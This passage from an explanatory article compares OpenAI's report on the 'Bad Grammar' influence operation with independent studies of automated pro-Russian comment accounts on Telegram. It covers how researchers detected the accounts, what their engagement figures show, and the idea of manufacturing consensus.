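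But good English can help an operation reach more people when an editor has to approve the text. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Bad Grammar's comments didn't need an editor's approval to appear on Telegram, so better English would not have made them more prominent in the thread, though it might have drawn a few more replies.

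## Independent studies of pro-Russian comment accounts on Telegram

Neither of the two main independent studies of pro-Russian comments on Telegram identifies Bad Grammar. Kireev and colleagues studied accounts in large Russian-language channels, while the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the company OpenMinds studied channels in occupied Ukraine. Both teams had to work out which of millions of public comments were fake, whereas OpenAI already knew what its models had written and looked for that text on Telegram.

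### Finding accounts by their repeated texts

Kireev and colleagues collected 17.3 million messages from 13 channels, the largest of which had 2.3 million subscribers. Much of this was old chat history, which lacks messages that moderators had deleted, so the researchers also recorded new messages in 11 of the channels as they appeared, from 16 August to 16 October 2023, and could later check which ones had disappeared.

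The researchers had already noticed two traits among suspicious accounts. The usernames were either meaningless strings, such as "fymopexiruf", or Western names, and the replies were statements that ignored what the other person had written, whereas ordinary users tend to begin with something like "I agree" or "but". Two of the researchers independently read the comments in one lightly moderated channel and labelled an account as propaganda only if it had both traits. Their labels almost always matched.

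The labelled accounts also copied each other's texts word for word, which ordinary users rarely do with anything longer than 30 characters. The researchers searched the other channels for the same texts, checked the matches by hand and added the new accounts' messages to the search. They repeated this until they found no more accounts. The manual check mattered because some real people had copied the propaganda to make fun of it.

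The researchers identified 6,250 propaganda accounts and 78,370 messages, about 1.8% of the messages recorded live. They had picked most of the channels because they had seen propaganda there, so the percentage can't be generalized to Telegram as a whole. They did not attribute the network to any state or group or judge how automated it was.

Moderators deleted between 19.9% and 94.7% of the propaganda messages, depending on the channel. The rate was highest on the channel of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, so sharing a channel's views evidently did not protect the accounts. RT's moderators may have treated them as ordinary spam. The moderators of another channel, who deleted 87.5% of the propaganda, told the researchers that they put a lot of work into checking every message. Some of Bad Grammar's comments may also have been deleted before many people saw them, which would help explain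 the poor response, but OpenAI did not report on deletions.

### What replies can and cannot show

The propaganda messages received an average of 0.42 replies, compared with 0.43 for messages from ordinary users. Kireev and colleagues concluded that users may not be able to tell the two apart. They also came across a smaller pro-Ukrainian network of 53 accounts, whose messages received an average of 0.65 replies.

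This suggests that Bad Grammar's lack of engagement may not mean people recognise fake comments and ignore them. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024) also supports this. The researchers took 11 comments from the busiest account in their sample and found 247 identical ones, posted by 163 accounts. Many of these copies got reactions and written replies from people who appeared to be genuine.

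However, the comparison with ordinary users is imperfect. The propaganda accounts mostly replied to messages about politics, especially the war in Ukraine, where arguments start easily. Many of the ordinary users' messages, such as "yes" or a single emoji, invite no reply. A fairer test would compare the propaganda with genuine comments of similar length on the same subjects.

A reply to a comment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since it may be a correction or an insult. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* (2026) counted the emoji reactions to 104 automated accounts before Armenia's parliamentary election. Of 14,617 reactions, 5,201 were negative, including thumbs-down and clown faces. The positive ones were more concentrated in channels that already promoted the same views, and the researchers suggested that the accounts had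 reinforced existing audiences instead of persuading new ones. Any reactions that Bad Grammar got on the pro-Russian channel @Slavyangrad would likewise be weak evidence that it had persuaded anyone.

### Stock texts and tailored replies

Propaganda accounts post stock texts meant for any discussion, so their replies often don't fit the conversation. In one exchange quoted by Kireev and colleagues, a user asked sarcastically what Putin's birthday had to do with the subject, and a propaganda account replied by wishing Putin a happy birthday. The researchers used such mismatches to build a detector that analyzes a reply together with the message it answers. The detector was right more than 97% of the time, while human moderators in the three most strictly moderated channels caught about 86% of the propaganda.

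Bad Grammar asked ChatGPT for replies to particular posts, which could make this kind of mismatch much rarer. This is an inference, because nobody has tested the detector on the operation's comments. In the closest test, the researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make the stock texts shorter and more informal. The detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 95.7% on a sample of 1,000 messages. But GPT-4 received only the stock text, not the message being answered, so it couldn't make the reply fit that message better.

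In one case, the detector missed a propaganda account that added its own good wishes after a user congratulated Putin on turning 71. The reply made sense this time, and the researchers admitted that a human couldn't have spotted the account from that exchange either. Comments tailored to the conversation would also have escaped their search for repeated texts, which works only if at least one long message appears twice.

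Later studies found accounts that did tailor their comments. OpenMinds, which works with governments to counter influence operations, examined Moldovan channels before the September 2025 parliamentary election, in a study that the Kyiv Post reprinted. It found 462 automated accounts, and 95% of their comments were unique. The accounts used AI to tailor comments to the post and to earlier comments, sometimes with silly results. Under a post about rain in the town of Comrat, all 13 comments came from these accounts and tried to use the weather to attack President Maia Sandu, with one accusing her of controlling it.

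Researchers can still find such accounts by their behaviour, even when tailored comments defeat a search for identical texts. In the Armenian study, DFRLab and its partners looked for accounts that commented in at least five channels, were active on most days and kept returning to the same public figure. Some mentioned either the prime minister or the head of the Armenian church in about half of their comments. The researchers then reviewed the suspected accounts by hand and removed those that seemed to be having real discussions. It is unknown how many quieter accounts the search missed. A persona who talks about grocery prices one day and immigration the next would be harder to find this way.

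### Automated comments in occupied Ukraine

DFRLab's *Digital occupation*, written with OpenMinds and published in July 2025, covers 3,634 accounts that were active between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers began with 2.9 million comments from 110 channels connected to occupied areas. They looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical comments, especially ones that other accounts had also posted. Another sign was an odd profile, such as the many with random usernames or with a username that stayed the same while the account changed from a woman's name to a man's. Posting times did not help identify the accounts, because they kept roughly the same hours as real users.

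After adding more channels, the team had 316,790 comments by these accounts in channels for occupied territories. Only about a third were unique, and one text about the threat of a world war appeared 103 times. The comments praised Russia's army and its repairs to the water supply, or attacked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Nearly one in six comments targeted him.

The researchers believe that the operators often used language models to turn one message into many versions. They cite comments that repeated the same idea in different words, and others that were grammatical but made little sense. A few criticised Russia by accident. The researchers argue that someone with poor Russian would be unlikely to write such strange comments with sound grammar. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence is much weaker than OpenAI's because the researchers had no record of a model writing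 the texts. Older software that swaps words for synonyms can produce similar nonsense.

On 11 May 2024, less than three weeks before OpenAI exposed Bad Grammar, one account published 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, or one every 36 seconds for about 14 hours. It was never active again. Only 29 of the comments were in channels for occupied territories. The account covered 40 of the 69 themes that the researchers had identified. Most accounts in the study left isolated comments and stayed out of discussions, but this one adapted its replies to what people had said.

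Such accounts were easy to replace. Between 8 and 10 April 2024, 208 accounts stopped posting, apparently because Telegram had removed them, and at least 110 new ones appeared around the same time.

### Manufacturing consensus

A comment may affect readers even if nobody replies to it. DFRLab and OpenMinds describe the accounts' purpose as "manufacturing consensus", an idea they credit to Samuel Woolley, in which large numbers of fake comments make a view look like majority opinion. People who already hold the view may then feel freer to express it, while those who disagree may keep quiet. That silence could benefit an occupying authority even if the comments change nobody's mind.

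Creating an appearance of agreement depends more on the number of visible comments than on replies. An angry local who replies to contradict a comment can even spoil that appearance. Likes and replies are therefore a poor measure of success for an operation with this aim, and its share of the comments in each thread is a better one. In the first 110 channels, the accounts wrote only about 3% of all comments, but under one post they wrote five of the six. In Moldova, OpenMinds found that automated accounts wrote 12.8% of comments overall and more than half in 16 channels.

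Bad Grammar probably did not create a false majority in most threads, since other commenters usually outnumbered it. Its English personas were also badly suited to faking agreement because they sometimes argued with each other. The Russian comments were better suited to it because they consistently made accusations against the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova.

DFRLab and OpenMinds cite evidence that online comments can shape views during a crisis, so the comments could plausibly have influenced people in occupied Ukraine. However, they did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's opinion.

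Fake comments can also do damage without persuading anyone. One Moldovan channel warned its readers that answering "Kremlin bots" only created the illusion of a debate, and eventually removed all its previous comments, including any from real readers.

### Bad Grammar beside the larger networks

The table compares what OpenAI reported about Bad Grammar with the four sets of accounts for which researchers published totals.

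| Where the accounts commented | Source | Period studied | Accounts | Comments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in Russian and English (Bad Grammar) | OpenAI | Reported in May 2024 | At least a dozen | No total | Very few likes or replies |
| Large Russian-language channels | Kireev and colleagues | August to October 2023 | 6,250 | 78,370 | 0.42 replies per comment |
| Channels for occupied Ukraine | DFRLab | January 2024 to April 2025 | 3,634 | 316,790 | No total |
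| Moldovan channels | Kyiv Post | July to September 2025 | 462 | 62,229 | More than 14,000 reactions |
| Armenian channels | DFRLab | December 2025 to June 2026 | 104 | 13,226 | 14,617 reactions |

Bad Grammar was probably smaller than the networks with thousands of accounts, but the account totals exaggerate the difference. OpenAI's count of a dozen accounts is a minimum, while the larger totals include many accounts that replaced others. More than half of the accounts that Kireev and colleagues found were active for less than a day.

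The number of accounts is also not a reliable basis for estimating the number of comments. The accounts in the Russian-language channels averaged about 13 comments each, and those in Moldova about 135. At these rates, a dozen accounts would have produced about 150 to 1,600 comments. If each had posted as fast as the busy account did on 11 May 2024, they could have produced more than 16,000 in a day. OpenAI's Category 1 rating does not show how many comments the operation posted, since it reflects spread rather than volume.

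Some of Bad Grammar's accounts could be among the 3,634, since both groups were active on Telegram in early 2024, but outsiders can't easily check without OpenAI's list. OpenMinds had better evidence for linking the Moldovan network to Russia's other operations. Three-quarters of that network's accounts also commented in Russian and Ukrainian channels, and eight had appeared in networks the company had investigated in occupied Ukraine.

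Unless the same accounts appear in both operations, similar behaviour is weak evidence that one operator ran them. Both Bad Grammar and the accounts that DFRLab and OpenMinds studied in *Digital occupation* reacted to the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, but this was one of the biggest news stories of the year in Russia, and almost anyone posting about Russian politics would have mentioned it. Their messages also differed. The accounts in *Digital occupation* praised the Russian security services and blamed Ukraine, while Bad Grammar's new Tajikistan accounts called for unity between Tajiks and Russians. One operator could have given different groups of accounts different tasks, but two unconnected operators following the same news would have produced the same pattern.
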